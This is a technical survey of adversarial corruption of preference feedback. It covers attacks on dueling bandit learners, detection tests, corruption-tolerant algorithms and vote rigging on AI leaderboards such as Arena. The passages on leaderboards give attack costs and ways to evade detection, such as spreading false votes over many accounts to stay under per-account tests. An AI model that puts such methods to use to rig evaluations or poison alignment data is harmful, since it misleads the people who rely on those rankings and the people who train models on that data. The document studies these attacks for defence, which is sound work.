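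Later work studies more realistic attackers, though some are less stealthy. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who can add fake records, such as reviews from invented users, but cannot alter genuine feedback. Each fake reward must be a valid value, which rules out the unlimited changes that Wang and colleagues allow.

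The attacker waits until the learner has played a rival on the order of log T times, then adds enough fake records with the minimum reward to push the rival's average well below the target's. An optimistic learner will not try the rival again for the rest of the run. A second version adds the fake records in small batches, spaced out to look less suspicious but close enough together that the rival's average doesn't recover.

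Zeng and colleagues tested both versions on ten films with yes-or-no ratings based on MovieLens data. The attacker's target was the least popular film. Over a million rounds, the learner chose it 99.68 percent of the time, averaged over 20 runs. When the attacker added the same number of fake records at random times, the learner chose it 0.02 percent of the time.

The formal guarantee does not cover this experiment because, at these settings, it requires the target's average reward to exceed the lowest possible reward by more than 5. According to the paper, a weaker condition, checked when the fake records are inserted, is enough.

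This attack does create a change, because a rival's honest results come before the fake ones. In the experiment, the attacker waits for 346 honest results. If the fake zeros then pull the rival's average down from 0.7 to 0.2, the drop is about twice what the overlap test would allow. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out detection and filtering.

An attacker who acts before the learner starts does not have this problem. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) studies learners that begin with a log of earlier data, which an attacker can alter. Zeng and colleagues report that such an attack can succeed even when the target's average reward is the lowest possible, so the attacker cannot make any other option look worse than the target.

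### Trusted comparisons

The operator cannot detect consistent tampering from one pair's reported results alone. Suppose users choose arm A over B 60 percent of the time, B over C 60 percent of the time, and A over C 69 percent of the time. An attacker wants to promote C, the worst of the three.

One remedy is to collect some comparisons that the intruder cannot alter, perhaps from paid raters who answer over a secure channel. If the intruder makes C beat A in 60 percent of reports, the operator would expect A to win about 40 of 100 trusted comparisons. Instead, A will win about 69, a difference of about six standard deviations. This assumes that the trusted raters have the same preferences as the users, since otherwise a difference in taste will look like tampering.

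The learner can also skip detection and rely on trusted results alone. Rangi and colleagues describe a method that verifies every reward until it has identified the best arm with high confidence, then plays only that arm and ignores all further feedback. Its regret grows only as log T, even if the attacker falsifies every unverified reward. The method needs on the order of log T/Δ² verified rewards for each inferior arm with gap Δ. They also prove that no method can restore logarithmic regret if the number of verifications grows more slowly than log T. In the three-arm example, with a horizon of 100 million rounds, the formula gives about 2,300 trusted comparisons, ignoring constant factors.

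Small gaps make this much more expensive. With only N verified rewards and an attacker who can falsify all the others, Rangi and colleagues prove that some problems force a regret of at least order

T√(K/N).

This is the square-root law applied to the N trusted results. If each verification counts as one unit of regret, the total regret, including verifications, is at least of order T^(2/3). A learner that ignores feedback after choosing its arm will also miss any later shift in preferences.

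### Several independent sources

An operator without trusted raters may still know which rater supplied each result. If most raters are honest and the rest collude, the operator may be able to identify the colluders from their answers.

Suppose 100 raters each compare C with A and C with B. Thirty of them always vote for C, and the other 70 honestly follow the true preferences. On average, C wins about 52 percent of the time against A and 58 percent against B, so it looks like the Condorcet winner. If all raters were alike and their two answers independent, about 30 would vote for C both times. But with 30 raters always voting for C, the expected number is about 39, which is around 3.5 standard deviations higher. The pooled win rates alone would not show this excess.

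*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) develops this idea for colluders who know the true scores, the algorithm and every honest vote. The method has each rater compare one item with several others and flags raters whose combined answers are unusually far from the median. It removes the flagged raters only when there are too many to be explained by chance, then ranks the items using the remaining votes. Asking the same rater again does not help, because in this model everyone repeats their earlier answer.

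The method produces a reliable ranking as long as honest raters clearly outnumber colluders and each pair has enough raters. Datar and colleagues also prove that once colluders make up half of the raters, no algorithm can guarantee a better than even chance of a reliable ranking. The colluders can then vote as honest people would if a different ranking were true, so no one can tell from the data which half is lying.

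Honest raters also have to share the same preferences, apart from random variation. Real users do not, and 30 sincere fans of C would produce the same pattern as 30 colluders. Having many raters doesn't help if the intruder controls a single channel that carries all their answers, since the false reports will then agree. How much regret a learner has when several sources are imperfect is a separate question for methods that tolerate corruption.

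### Structure that links pairs

The third remedy assumes a relationship between win probabilities for different pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C. In the three-arm example, both of those odds are 1.5 to 1, so the odds of A beating C are 2.25 to 1, which is the 69 percent win probability above.

If the intruder falsifies only the comparisons between A and C, making C win 60 percent of the time, the odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A multiply to 3.375, instead of the 1 that consistent odds would give. In *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions*, Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) call such a cycle a certificate of corruption. With about 135 comparisons of each pair, the mismatch would be about four standard deviations.

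The cycle shows that something is wrong, but not which pair is false, because changing any one of the three would make the odds fit again. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, the true scores can be recovered only if honest pairs outnumber false ones among the pairs linking the two groups, for every way of splitting the arms in two. With three arms, only two pairs link any one arm to the others. If one of those is false, honest pairs are not a majority, so a single false pair can make the true scores impossible to identify.

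A more careful intruder leaves no mismatch. It can report that C beats A 60 percent of the time and B 69 percent of the time, and leave the comparisons of A with B unchanged. These reports fit the model, with C as the best arm. Agarwal and colleagues give a five-item example in which falsifying three of seven compared pairs lifts the worst item to second place without leaving evidence. In general, the intruder can pick a group of items and multiply the odds that each one beats each item outside the group by the same factor.

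The attack on RUCB alters exactly the pairs this recipe requires, those between the target and every other arm. With ten arms, that is nine of the 45 pairs. If the attacker forces the same win rate against every rival, the odds will not fit the untouched comparisons unless the rivals are equally good. But the attacker can learn the rivals' ranking from those comparisons and adjust the forced win rates to match.

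Even the crude version may escape detection. If the attacker makes C win 95 percent of its reported comparisons with both A and B, the odds around the cycle multiply to 1.5, a mismatch that takes many results to detect. With only 108 comparisons of C against each rival, the mismatch is less than one standard deviation. If the forced rate were 60 percent instead, RUCB would compare C with its rivals far more often, but the check would also need over a thousand comparisons of A with B, two arms the learner is trying to discard.

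Tampering is harder to detect under weaker assumptions about the preferences. Besides strong stochastic transitivity, *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* lists the stochastic triangle inequality, which says that one arm's margin over another cannot exceed the sum of its margin over an intermediate arm and that arm's margin over the other. If C beats A 60 percent of the time and A beats B 60 percent of the time, the two conditions together allow C to beat B anywhere from 60 to 70 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry–Luce model requires about 69 percent. An attacker who makes C beat both A and B 60 percent of the time would therefore violate the Bradley–Terry–Luce model but satisfy the two weaker conditions.

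A few false pairs are easier to detect when there are many arms. *CURATRON* (2024), a method for cleaning the preference data used to align language models, separates a table of win rates into a regular part and a small number of corrupted entries. It is guaranteed to flag only corrupted pairs. But its main corollary limits corrupted entries to n/(1024μ²) for n items, where μ is at least 1, so it allows none when there are fewer than 1,024 items.

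All these checks work only if honest preferences have the assumed structure. In 2021, Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier designed tests of stochastic transitivity that run while comparisons arrive. When the tester can choose which pairs to compare, the expected number of comparisons is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. A failed test shows that the reports violate transitivity, but honest preferences sometimes violate it too. For example, Jamieson and colleagues found no Condorcet winner in Microsoft search data, so that data would fail a check for a consistent ranking even without tampering.

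## Learners that tolerate tampering without detecting it

Some learners do not try to tell false reports from honest ones. Instead, they limit how much regret a given amount of feedback corruption can cause, with guarantees of the form

regret ≤ (regret without corruption) + (a factor) × C,

where C is the corruption budget and regret is measured on the true preferences. Such a guarantee holds whenever the false reports arrive, even if they start with the first comparison. The factor depends mainly on whether the adversary sees which pair the learner has chosen.

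### Why regret must grow with C

Agarwal and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid regret of order C. In their example, arm 1 beats arm 2 with probability ½ + Δ. The adversary turns a share 4Δ/(1 + 2Δ) of arm 1's wins into losses, which lowers its reported win rate to ½ − Δ. The reports then look the same as untampered reports would if arm 2 were better by the same margin.

This takes 2Δ false results per round on average, so the budget lasts about C/(2Δ) rounds. As in the film example, the learner's regrets in the two services add up to Δ per round, or C/2 over the whole period, so one of them must be at least C/4. The gap cancels out because a smaller gap adds less regret per round but makes the budget last longer. With a gap of 0.1 and C = 1,000, the deception lasts 5,000 rounds and causes a regret of at least 250 in one of the services.

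This adversary uses up its budget even in rounds when the learner plays an arm against itself. An adversary that sees the pair first can save those false results for later. By the earlier calculation, it then needs only about 4R false results to mislead a learner whose regret without tampering is R. To withstand C false results, a learner must therefore accept regret of at least about C/4 even when there is no tampering.

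### The first learners with such guarantees

Agarwal and colleagues call their learner Winner Isolation With Recourse (WIWR). It treats one arm, the anchor, as the current best and compares it in each round with a randomly drawn challenger. A challenger that has won most of its comparisons with the anchor so far becomes the new anchor. The learner divides the run into periods of growing length. In each period, it draws an arm with probability inversely proportional to the square of the arm's estimated gap. It bases these estimates on the previous period alone, so older false results no longer distort them.

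Corruption adds regret of order K²C/Δ, where Δ is now the smallest gap. With ten arms and a gap of 0.1, C is multiplied by 1,000. The factor is this large because false results can displace the best arm as anchor, and the learner then needs about K rounds to draw that arm again. Meanwhile, it measures all the other arms against the wrong anchor. The learner is also slow to start, because it draws all the arms equally often throughout the first period. With ten arms, 100 million rounds and a failure probability of 1 percent, that period lasts about 1.5 million rounds.

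Agarwal and colleagues left open whether the corruption term has to depend on the gap. Saha and Gaillard later showed that it does not, with a bound for Versatile-DB whose corruption term is 2C. Neither learner needs to know C in advance. But in both bounds, C includes all of the best arm's altered results, including those in pairs the learner never plays. If an intruder alters results in every round, C is therefore of order T and the bounds become useless, even if the learner receives only a few of the false results.

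### How RCDB weights comparisons

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* introduces Robust Contextual Dueling Bandit (RCDB), a learner for an adversary that sees both the pair and its true result. RCDB also handles problems in which the best choice varies from round to round. Each round brings a context, such as a prompt, and a set of actions, such as possible answers. A list of d numbers, called features, describes each action in that context. The action's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and the learner has to estimate the d weights. The probability that one action beats another increases with the difference between their rewards.

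Because all contexts share the same weights, one comparison provides information about many others, but one false result can also distort many predictions. A false result does the most harm when it concerns a combination of features that the learner has rarely tested, since few other results can outweigh it.

RCDB therefore gives uncertain comparisons less influence. Let z be the difference between the two actions' features. A matrix V records how thoroughly earlier comparisons have tested each direction in feature space, and the uncertainty of the new comparison is

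u = √(zᵀ V⁻¹ z).

The comparison gets the weight

w = min(1, s/u), where s = √d / (C√κ).

Here κ is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward differences into win probabilities. For the logistic function, κ is about 0.1 if the unknown weight vector has length at most 1, and about 0.018 if the limit is 2.

Suppose d = 5, κ = 0.1 and C = 100, so s is about 0.07. The first comparison in an untested direction of length 1 has an uncertainty of 1 and gets only 7 percent of full weight. If the learner keeps testing that direction, the weight given to each new comparison rises, reaching full weight after about 3,700 comparisons.

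The learner fits the unknown weights by maximum likelihood, which balances the observed results against the predicted ones. Reversing a result shifts this balance by w·z. On the scale used for the uncertainty, the shift has size w·u, which is at most s. All C false results together can therefore shift the balance by at most sC = √(d/κ). Chance alone causes an error of about this size, so the learner's margin of error stays within a constant factor of what it would need without an adversary.

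In each round, RCDB picks the pair with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty. The resulting regret is at most of order

d√T/κ + dC/κ,

up to logarithmic factors. The first term comes from rounds with full weight, as in an ordinary contextual problem. The second comes from rounds with reduced weight, because RCDB discounts honest results along with false ones and so learns more slowly. This regret adds up the reward shortfalls of both actions without halving them.

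### A construction that hides the best arm

Di and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on this bound in general by more than logarithmic factors. To prove this for the corruption term, they construct a problem with d actions, each with its own feature. One action has a reward of ¼ and beats each of the others with probability ¾, while the others are evenly matched. Whenever the learner compares the best action with another, the adversary replaces the result with a fair coin toss. Every comparison then looks like an even match, so the data contain no evidence of which action is best.

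The adversary can do this for C comparisons. Each round compares two actions, so the first Cd/4 rounds have Cd/2 places to fill, and at most half of the actions can appear C times. If the best action appears fewer than C times, the learner still has no information about it. With ten actions and C = 1,000, this stage lasts 2,500 rounds. The best action then fills fewer than 1,000 of the 5,000 places, so at least 4,000 go to inferior actions. Each of these adds ¼ to the regret, for a total of at least 1,000.

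This result is consistent with Versatile-DB's bound of 2C. An adversary that had to act before the learner chose would need to alter the result of every pair that includes the best action, in every round. Versatile-DB's definition of C counts all these changes, so C already includes the factor that appears as d in RCDB's bound.

### Choosing a budget without knowing C

RCDB needs C, the number of false results, to set its weights. When C is unknown, Di and colleagues use an assumed budget C₀ instead. The regret bound is then of order d(√T + C₀)/κ as long as C stays below C₀. If C exceeds C₀, there is no useful guarantee.

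A corruption budget of order √T does not change the order of the bound. Di and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by He and colleagues that a learner cannot do much better against an adversary that sees its choices. If a learner's regret is near-optimal without corruption, some attack using on the order of √T false results makes its regret linear in T.

The variant RCDB-S removes κ from the √T term when the win probability follows the logistic function. A learner with low regret mostly compares good actions with each other, and the logistic function is steepest for close matches. RCDB-S estimates this local slope instead of assuming the smallest possible slope. With five features and a weight vector of length up to 2, its bound has a fixed term of about 330,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Without corruption, this bound is lower than the original only after about 1.5 million rounds. The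 corruption term still depends on κ because the adversary can choose to falsify results where the slope is small.

### What the RCDB simulations tested

Di and colleagues compared RCDB with three other learners under the four attack policies described earlier. The simulations used five features, 32 actions, 2,000 rounds and 45 false results, with regret averaged over ten runs. RCDB had the lowest regret under every attack. One competitor, MaxPairUCB, uses the same rule for choosing pairs but does not weight results, so RCDB's lower regret is good evidence that the weighting helps. Regret was much higher when the attacker reversed a result only if the truly preferred action had won. In another test, regret grew roughly in proportion to the number of false results, which ranged from 20 to 200.

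None of the competitors was designed to withstand corruption, and the tests did not include WIWR or Versatile-DB. The same 32 actions were available in every round with the same features, so the simulations did not test changing contexts. They also do little to test the size of the theoretical bound, because with these settings and constants of one, the bound is about 25,000, more than the largest regret possible in 2,000 rounds.

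### AA-RUCB and its margin

AA-RUCB, the defense that Lyu and colleagues propose, adds a margin to RUCB's optimistic win rates. For a pair compared n times by round t, the margin is

αA√(ln t) / (K²n),

where α is RUCB's exploration setting and A is an upper limit on the number of false results, which the operator must supply. Lyu and colleagues state that regret is of order K² log T + A√(log T). In their simulations, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds.

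The added margin is too small to justify this bound at realistic horizons. An attacker who spends the whole budget on one pair can shift its win rate by A/n. The margin is α√(ln t)/K² times that shift, or about 2 percent of it for ten arms, α = 0.6 and round 500,000. It covers the full shift only after exp(K⁴/α²) rounds, which is about 10^12,064 for the same values. The theorem's bound includes the maximum regret for every round until then, so it gives no protection in any real run.

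In one of the simulations, the budget was 10√T, or about 7,070 false results in 500,000 rounds. An attacker could use it to report a bad target arm as the winner of every comparison with a rival. After 424 such comparisons, the rival's optimistic win rate against the target stays below ½ until the end of the run. Doing this to all nine rivals takes at most 3,816 false results, little more than half the budget. If the learner can pair its champion with itself, as the proofs assume, it then plays the target for the rest of the run and its regret is linear.

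The stated order also conflicts with the lower bound from the hiding construction, which is of order KC when each arm has its own feature. With ten arms and 500,000 rounds, √(log T) is about 3.6, so A√(log T) is smaller than KA. The conflict disappears once √(log T) is larger than K, after the very long initial stage.

The final formula also wrongly leaves out comparisons that include the best arm, adding up only those between inferior arms. With two arms, the sum is therefore empty. For α = 4 and a failure probability of 1 percent, the formula then limits regret to about 5.4, regardless of the length of the run or the budget C. This limit cannot be correct, because regret must grow with C even with two arms.

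A margin of A/n would cover the worst case from the start. Ignoring random variation, a rival with gap Δ could then stay in contention for about 2A/Δ comparisons with the best arm. Each comparison adds Δ/2 to the regret, so the total is about A per rival and KA overall, the same order as the lower bound. Comparisons between rivals could add more.

### Errors that fade over time

Honest users can also give misleading feedback, especially while they are still learning what they like. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* studies users whose errors shrink as they gain experience. It assumes that the options form a continuous range and that the users' utility has a single peak. In round t, an error can change the difference in utility between two options by at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), for some ρ between 0 and 1, so the total corruption over T rounds is at most of order T^ρ.

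The paper proves that regret is at least of order d·max(√T, T^ρ), where d is the number of dimensions, even if the learner knows ρ. Its gradient-based learner, RoSMID, matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. Earlier lower bounds for arbitrary corruption with the same total have the same form, so knowing that errors fade seems to help little. The paper calls this only a hint because those bounds concern different models.

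The proof needs a new argument because these errors only shift the probabilities of the comparison outcomes, and the shifts shrink over time. An adversary this weak cannot make the best option look exactly like the others, so the paper measures how much information about the best option remains in the corrupted feedback.

Errors do not raise the order of regret if they shrink at least as fast as 1/√t, the rate when ρ = ½. Over 100 million rounds, ignoring constants, errors shrinking at that rate total 10,000. When ρ = ¾, they total a million, although the error in the last round is only 0.01.

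### Several imperfect sources

Feedback for language models often comes from several annotators or automated judges, each with its own bias. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that makes a sequence of decisions in each of N episodes. After each episode, M sources compare the outcome with that of a fixed reference policy. Each source's probability of preferring the learner's outcome may differ from the ideal probability, but these differences add up to at most ω over the run.

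With N episodes and M sources of feedback, their learner has regret of order √(N/M) + ω, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove a lower bound of the same order. Adding sources reduces the first term, which comes from random noise, but not ω, which comes from bias, because all the sources may err in the same direction. With a million episodes and ω = 200, the formula gives 1,200 for one source, 400 for 25 sources and 300 for 100.

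Simply averaging the labels can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a learner that treats the average as unbiased has regret of order ω√N, or 200,000 in this example. The learner's confidence range allows for chance but not for bias, so the range can exclude the true value and the learner can keep choosing badly for many episodes. Their own learner avoids this by giving less weight to uncertain comparisons, much as RCDB does.

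The limit ω applies to every source separately. A single annotator who always lies would raise ω to nearly N and make the guarantee useless, even if all the others were honest. The model therefore suits many mildly biased sources better than a few malicious ones.

### Substituting the undetected total for C

A learner that tolerates tampering needs a corruption budget, which a detection test can supply. If the test limits undetected corruption to order √T, RCDB's regret is also of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

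In the earlier example with five arms and 100 million rounds, a cumulative-deviation test that knows the honest win probabilities limits the hidden total to about 310,000. RCDB can treat each arm as a feature. With κ = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, its bound is

5 × (10,000 + 310,000) / 0.1 = 16 million.

This is about 6 percent of the largest possible regret in this model. With 10 billion rounds, the share falls to about 0.6 percent.

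The calculation overstates the harm when one arm is clearly best. An intruder can hide 310,000 false wins only if the learner keeps comparing all the pairs until the end. The test also limits each pair's deviation to about 6.2√n after n comparisons, so the pair's reported win rate is off by at most about 6.2/√n. A learner like RUCB could use 6.2/√n as its uncertainty bonus.

Suppose the best arm beats a rival 60 percent of the time and the intruder favors the rival as much as the test allows. The rival's optimistic win rate is then 0.4 + 12.4/√n, which falls below ½ after about 15,400 comparisons. These comparisons add about 770 to the Condorcet regret. Four such rivals add about 3,100, not counting comparisons between rivals. For a fixed gap, this regret grows only as log T. If the gap can be arbitrarily small, the worst case is again of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

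These figures describe an ideal test, since a real operator has to estimate the honest win probabilities from trusted comparisons.

### When the substitution fails

The test limits the net number of false wins, while C counts every false result. This difference matters little for a fixed pair, because a false win and a false loss nearly cancel in the learner's estimates too. It matters much more when the same pair appears in different contexts.

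Suppose half of a service's users are beginners, who prefer a detailed answer to a short one 70 percent of the time. The other half are experts, who prefer the short answer 70 percent of the time. An intruder reverses enough results to make each group appear to have the other's preferences. The detailed answer still wins half of all reported comparisons, so a test of the two groups' combined results does not detect the tampering. But the learner now gives each group the answer it usually likes less, which adds 0.2 per round to the Condorcet regret, or 20 million over 100 million rounds.

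In RCDB's equations, false results from the two groups push the estimate in the same wrong direction. The difference in features between the two answers is +1 for beginners and −1 for experts. A false result lowers the detailed answer's score by 1 among beginners and raises it by 1 among experts. Multiplying each change by the difference in features gives −1 in both cases, so the errors add up.

The operator could test each group separately, but the intruder could then hide some false results in every group. By the same square-root calculation as for pairs, splitting the data into 100 equal groups raises the total number of false results the intruder can hide tenfold. If every context is new, the operator has no results to compare within a group and has to test the model's predictions instead.

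The substitution also fails when the false reports start with the first comparison, because the baseline then contains them too. RCDB can withstand such reports as long as there are no more than C₀. But if C₀ is 10,000 and an intruder falsifies a fifth of the results, the false reports exceed C₀ after 50,000 comparisons. The test finds no deviation from the baseline, so the operator gets no warning that the guarantee no longer holds.

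The substitution does not work for preference shifts either, because they can add regret in rounds that the test does not observe.

### Knowledge, cost and worst case

The table compares the main tolerant learners with a cumulative-deviation test under feedback corruption. Versatile-DB also covers preference shifts.

| Method | What the operator must supply | Regret when nobody tampers | Where protection ends |
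|---|---|---|---|
| WIWR | The horizon | (log T)/Δ per inferior arm, plus a large fixed amount | An intruder who sees the pair first |
| Versatile-DB | Nothing | (log T)/Δ per inferior arm | An intruder who sees the pair first |
| RCDB | Features, κ and a budget C₀ | Up to order d(√T + C₀)/κ | More than C₀ false results |
| Cumulative-deviation test | An honest baseline | The learner's own regret, plus monitoring and false alarms | Lies from the first comparison, or lies that cancel in the totals |

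A learner that tolerates an intruder who sees the pair incurs high regret when no attack comes. By the calculation above, a learner that withstands 10,000 false results has a regret of at least about 2,500 in an honest run. Versatile-DB's regret bound is about 3,500 for five arms with gaps of 0.1 and 100 million rounds, while RCDB's bound with C₀ = 10,000 is about a million for five features and κ = 0.1.

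An operator can use RCDB to tolerate attacks of up to about √T false results and a test to detect larger ones. The test would need a clean baseline and would have to check each context closely enough that false results cannot cancel each other out. Neither method would stop an intruder who starts falsifying results at the first comparison and falsifies more than C₀ of them.

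## Vote manipulation on public AI leaderboards

Public leaderboards that rank AI models by pairwise votes are exposed to feedback corruption, because anyone can vote and nobody can check whether a vote is sincere. The best known is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site picks the two models and reveals their names only after the vote, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes.

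Each model is an arm and each vote is a comparison. Unlike a dueling bandit learner, however, the site estimates a ranking of all the models rather than trying to show visitors the best one, so it does not minimize regret. False votes do harm by misranking models, and people who choose a model because of its rank incur any regret.

### How votes become ratings

Arena fits the Bradley–Terry–Luce model to the votes, choosing the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. A lead of r points corresponds to a win probability of

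1 / (1 + 10^(−r/400)),

so a model with a 10-point lead should win 51.4 percent of the time, and one with a 100-point lead 64 percent.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, point out that this method in effect ranks models by Borda score. If every pair has equal weight, the best-fitting ratings make each model's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins, so a model with a higher Borda score always gets a higher rating. With the three-arm matrix described at the start, a leaderboard would put arm 2 first even though it usually loses to arm 1.

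*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule that draws each pair of models with probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow that pair's confidence interval. If the results of two pairs are equally variable, a pair with 100 votes is drawn about 31 times as often as one with 1,000. In a simulation, this rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win probabilities as precisely as random sampling did with 6,800.

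Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gives most public models the same chance of appearing but can show new and leading models more often. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it. Outside researchers have criticized the sampling as uneven. The Decoder reports that they found maximum sampling rates above 34 percent for Google's and OpenAI's models, and that Arena's operators reject their conclusions.

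Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's weight by the probability that the site shows its pair, so that uneven sampling doesn't bias the ratings. A false vote therefore counts ten times as much if the site shows its pair a tenth as often.

### How many false votes it takes

To promote a model, an attacker has to recognize its answers even though the site hides its name, and then vote for it. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) simulated this attack in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, using 1,670,250 past votes from 477,322 users. They assumed the attacker identifies the target model correctly 95 percent of the time, which they considered realistic based on their own tests.

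Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to fourth took 322 false votes, and moving it to first took 3,127. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in few of the comparisons, so the attacker had to go through about 206,000 of them to cast the 3,127 votes. Less popular models were easier to move because they had fewer honest votes. A model in 129th place rose 50 places with 1,304 false votes.

Whether such attacks can be detected depends on how large their effect is relative to chance variation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 47,703 votes. If it wins half of its comparisons and none are ties, its win count has a standard deviation of about 109. The 322 false votes add about 161 wins beyond what honest votes would have given, or 1.5 standard deviations. The 3,127 votes add about 1,560, or 14 standard deviations. A one-place move near the top can therefore look like chance variation, but a test with a baseline of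 honest votes could easily detect the move to first place.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that votes on pairs without the target model also help, because the target rises when a competitor just above it falls. This study too used about 1.7 million past votes. With 20,000 new comparisons, an attacker who voted on every pair raised six models by an average of ten places. Voting only for the target raised them by at most five. For 22 other models, including many near the top, the average gain was only about two places even when the attacker voted on every pair. The abstract mentions "hundreds" of votes, but the smallest attack in the paper's table of averages uses 5,000 and gains five places.

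Smaller datasets are easier to manipulate. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) used 55,000 votes and, according to *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025), found that making 10 percent of votes bad could shift a model by up to five places. Fleisig and colleagues used about 100,000 votes on 55 models and added up to 10,000 false ones.

| Study | Past votes | Attack | Result |
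|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1.67 million | 3,127 votes for the target | From 5th place to 1st |
| Huang and colleagues | 1.67 million | 1,304 votes for the target | From 129th place to 79th |
| Min and colleagues | About 1.7 million | 20,000 votes on all pairs | Average gain of 10 places for six models |
| Fleisig and colleagues | About 100,000 | Up to 10,000 votes on all pairs | Gains of up to 20 places |

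Fleisig and colleagues also found that the number of votes needed to raise a model's rank grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. In their data, raising a model two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes. Arena's text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so the same gain there might take up to about 100,000. Random variation grows only with the square root of the number of votes, so an attack large enough to move a model is easier to detect on a leaderboard with more votes.

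### Manipulation without false votes

An attacker can also change which prompts the models answer. If a model is unusually good in one language, submitting many prompts in that language raises its rating even if every vote is sincere. Fleisig and colleagues raised models by up to 15 places this way. Adding copies of a model that the model being promoted beats more easily than its competitors do also raised some models by up to 15 places.

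Both methods change the mix of comparisons behind the average without falsifying any reports or changing anyone's preferences. A test for insincere votes would find nothing, but a test of overall win rates might detect the change in prompts.

To limit the effect of added copies, Fleisig and colleagues propose giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models. This cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. To counter skewed prompts, they suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight.

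### Testing one user's votes

The tests in earlier sections pool all results for a pair, regardless of who supplied them. Leaderboard operators instead look for suspicious users, so they also learn whose votes to discard.

Chiang and colleagues compare each of a user's votes with past votes on the same pair. Results are coded so that 1 means a win for the second model in the pair and 0 a win for the first. The vote's p-value is roughly the share of past results at least as high as the user's. After j votes, the test calculates

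M = −2 × (sum of the logarithms of the j p-values)

and compares M with a threshold from the chi-squared distribution with 2j degrees of freedom. It does this at five randomly chosen points in the user's first 100 votes, so that a user cannot plan around the checks. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a voting site for scientific questions, adopts the same test.

The paper tested the detection method on 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless and 25 who seemed normal. With the overall false-alarm rate set at 10 percent, the method caught 13 of the abnormal users and flagged one normal user. The paper's "90% true positive" figure is the share of flagged users who were abnormal; the method detected only 52 percent of the abnormal users. With one false alarm among only 25 normal users, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from near zero to about 20 percent.

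As published, the test has a more serious weakness against vote manipulation. A vote for the first model always has a p-value of 1 and adds nothing to M. A vote for the second model adds −2 log p, where p is that model's past win rate, while the threshold is always above 2j. Without ties, the test can therefore flag a user who always votes for the same model only if that model's typical win rate is below about 37 percent, so it would miss someone promoting a strong model.

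Huang and colleagues propose a likelihood test. For each user, it multiplies the probabilities that an honest user would have cast each vote, then compares the product with those of simulated honest users. They set the false-alarm rate at 1 percent, which would mean about 4,800 false alarms if the site tested all 477,322 users in their data. The rate could be higher in practice because honest users' tastes differ.

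This test detected attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking instead. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest publishing slightly inaccurate ratings, so that the operator can distinguish attackers who copy them from honest users. Adding more noise to the ratings makes detection easier but the public ranking less accurate.

Min and colleagues confirmed that the likelihood test can catch some attackers. But when an attacker made about 20 percent of the votes look normal, the detection rate fell to 20 percent, while the attack lost less than 15 percent of its effect.

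Because an attacker may use several accounts, the same study also tested discarding individual votes that contradict a pair's past results. With the cutoff at a 70 percent win rate, attackers who voted on all pairs still gained six or seven places. The filter also removes honest votes. If model A beats model B 80 percent of the time, the filter discards every new vote for B, so A appears to win all new comparisons. When two models are nearly even, it discards nothing.

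### Spreading the votes over many accounts

Suppose an attacker casts 3,000 false votes for a model that wins half of its honest comparisons. The model also receives 50,000 honest votes over the same period, spread evenly across 128 opponents. There are no ties.

The operator uses a more direct test than the published ones and flags an account if its record of votes for the target would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Six votes in a row for the target have a 1/64 chance, or 1.6 percent, so they do not trigger the test, but a seventh would. The attacker can therefore avoid detection by using 500 accounts with six votes each. The test would have to allow 18 votes in a row if the operator wanted fewer than one false alarm among 477,322 users who had each voted that often, and the attacker would then need only 167 accounts.

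When the votes are pooled, however, the false votes raise the total to about 28,000 wins in 53,000 comparisons. Honest voting would produce about 26,500.

| Votes tested together | Comparisons | Extra wins | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account's votes for the target | 6 | 3 | 2.4 |
| The target against one opponent | 414 | 12 | 1.2 |
| The target against all opponents | 53,000 | 1,500 | 13 |

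The last two rows do not depend on how many accounts the attacker uses. A test of each pair would still miss the attack, because the false votes are spread over 128 pairs. Checking that the odds are consistent across pairs might not help either, since the target gains against every opponent. Adding up all the target's comparisons does reveal the attack. Even if the operator had to estimate the honest win rate from 50,000 earlier votes, the excess would be about nine standard deviations.

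This pooled test cannot identify the false votes. The target's win rate could also have risen because voters' tastes changed or because they asked different questions. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* notes that the public judging the models changes, although many models on the site are fixed versions, which helps rule out a change in the model. An operator could use the pooled test to decide when to investigate, then look more closely at accounts that voted for the target.

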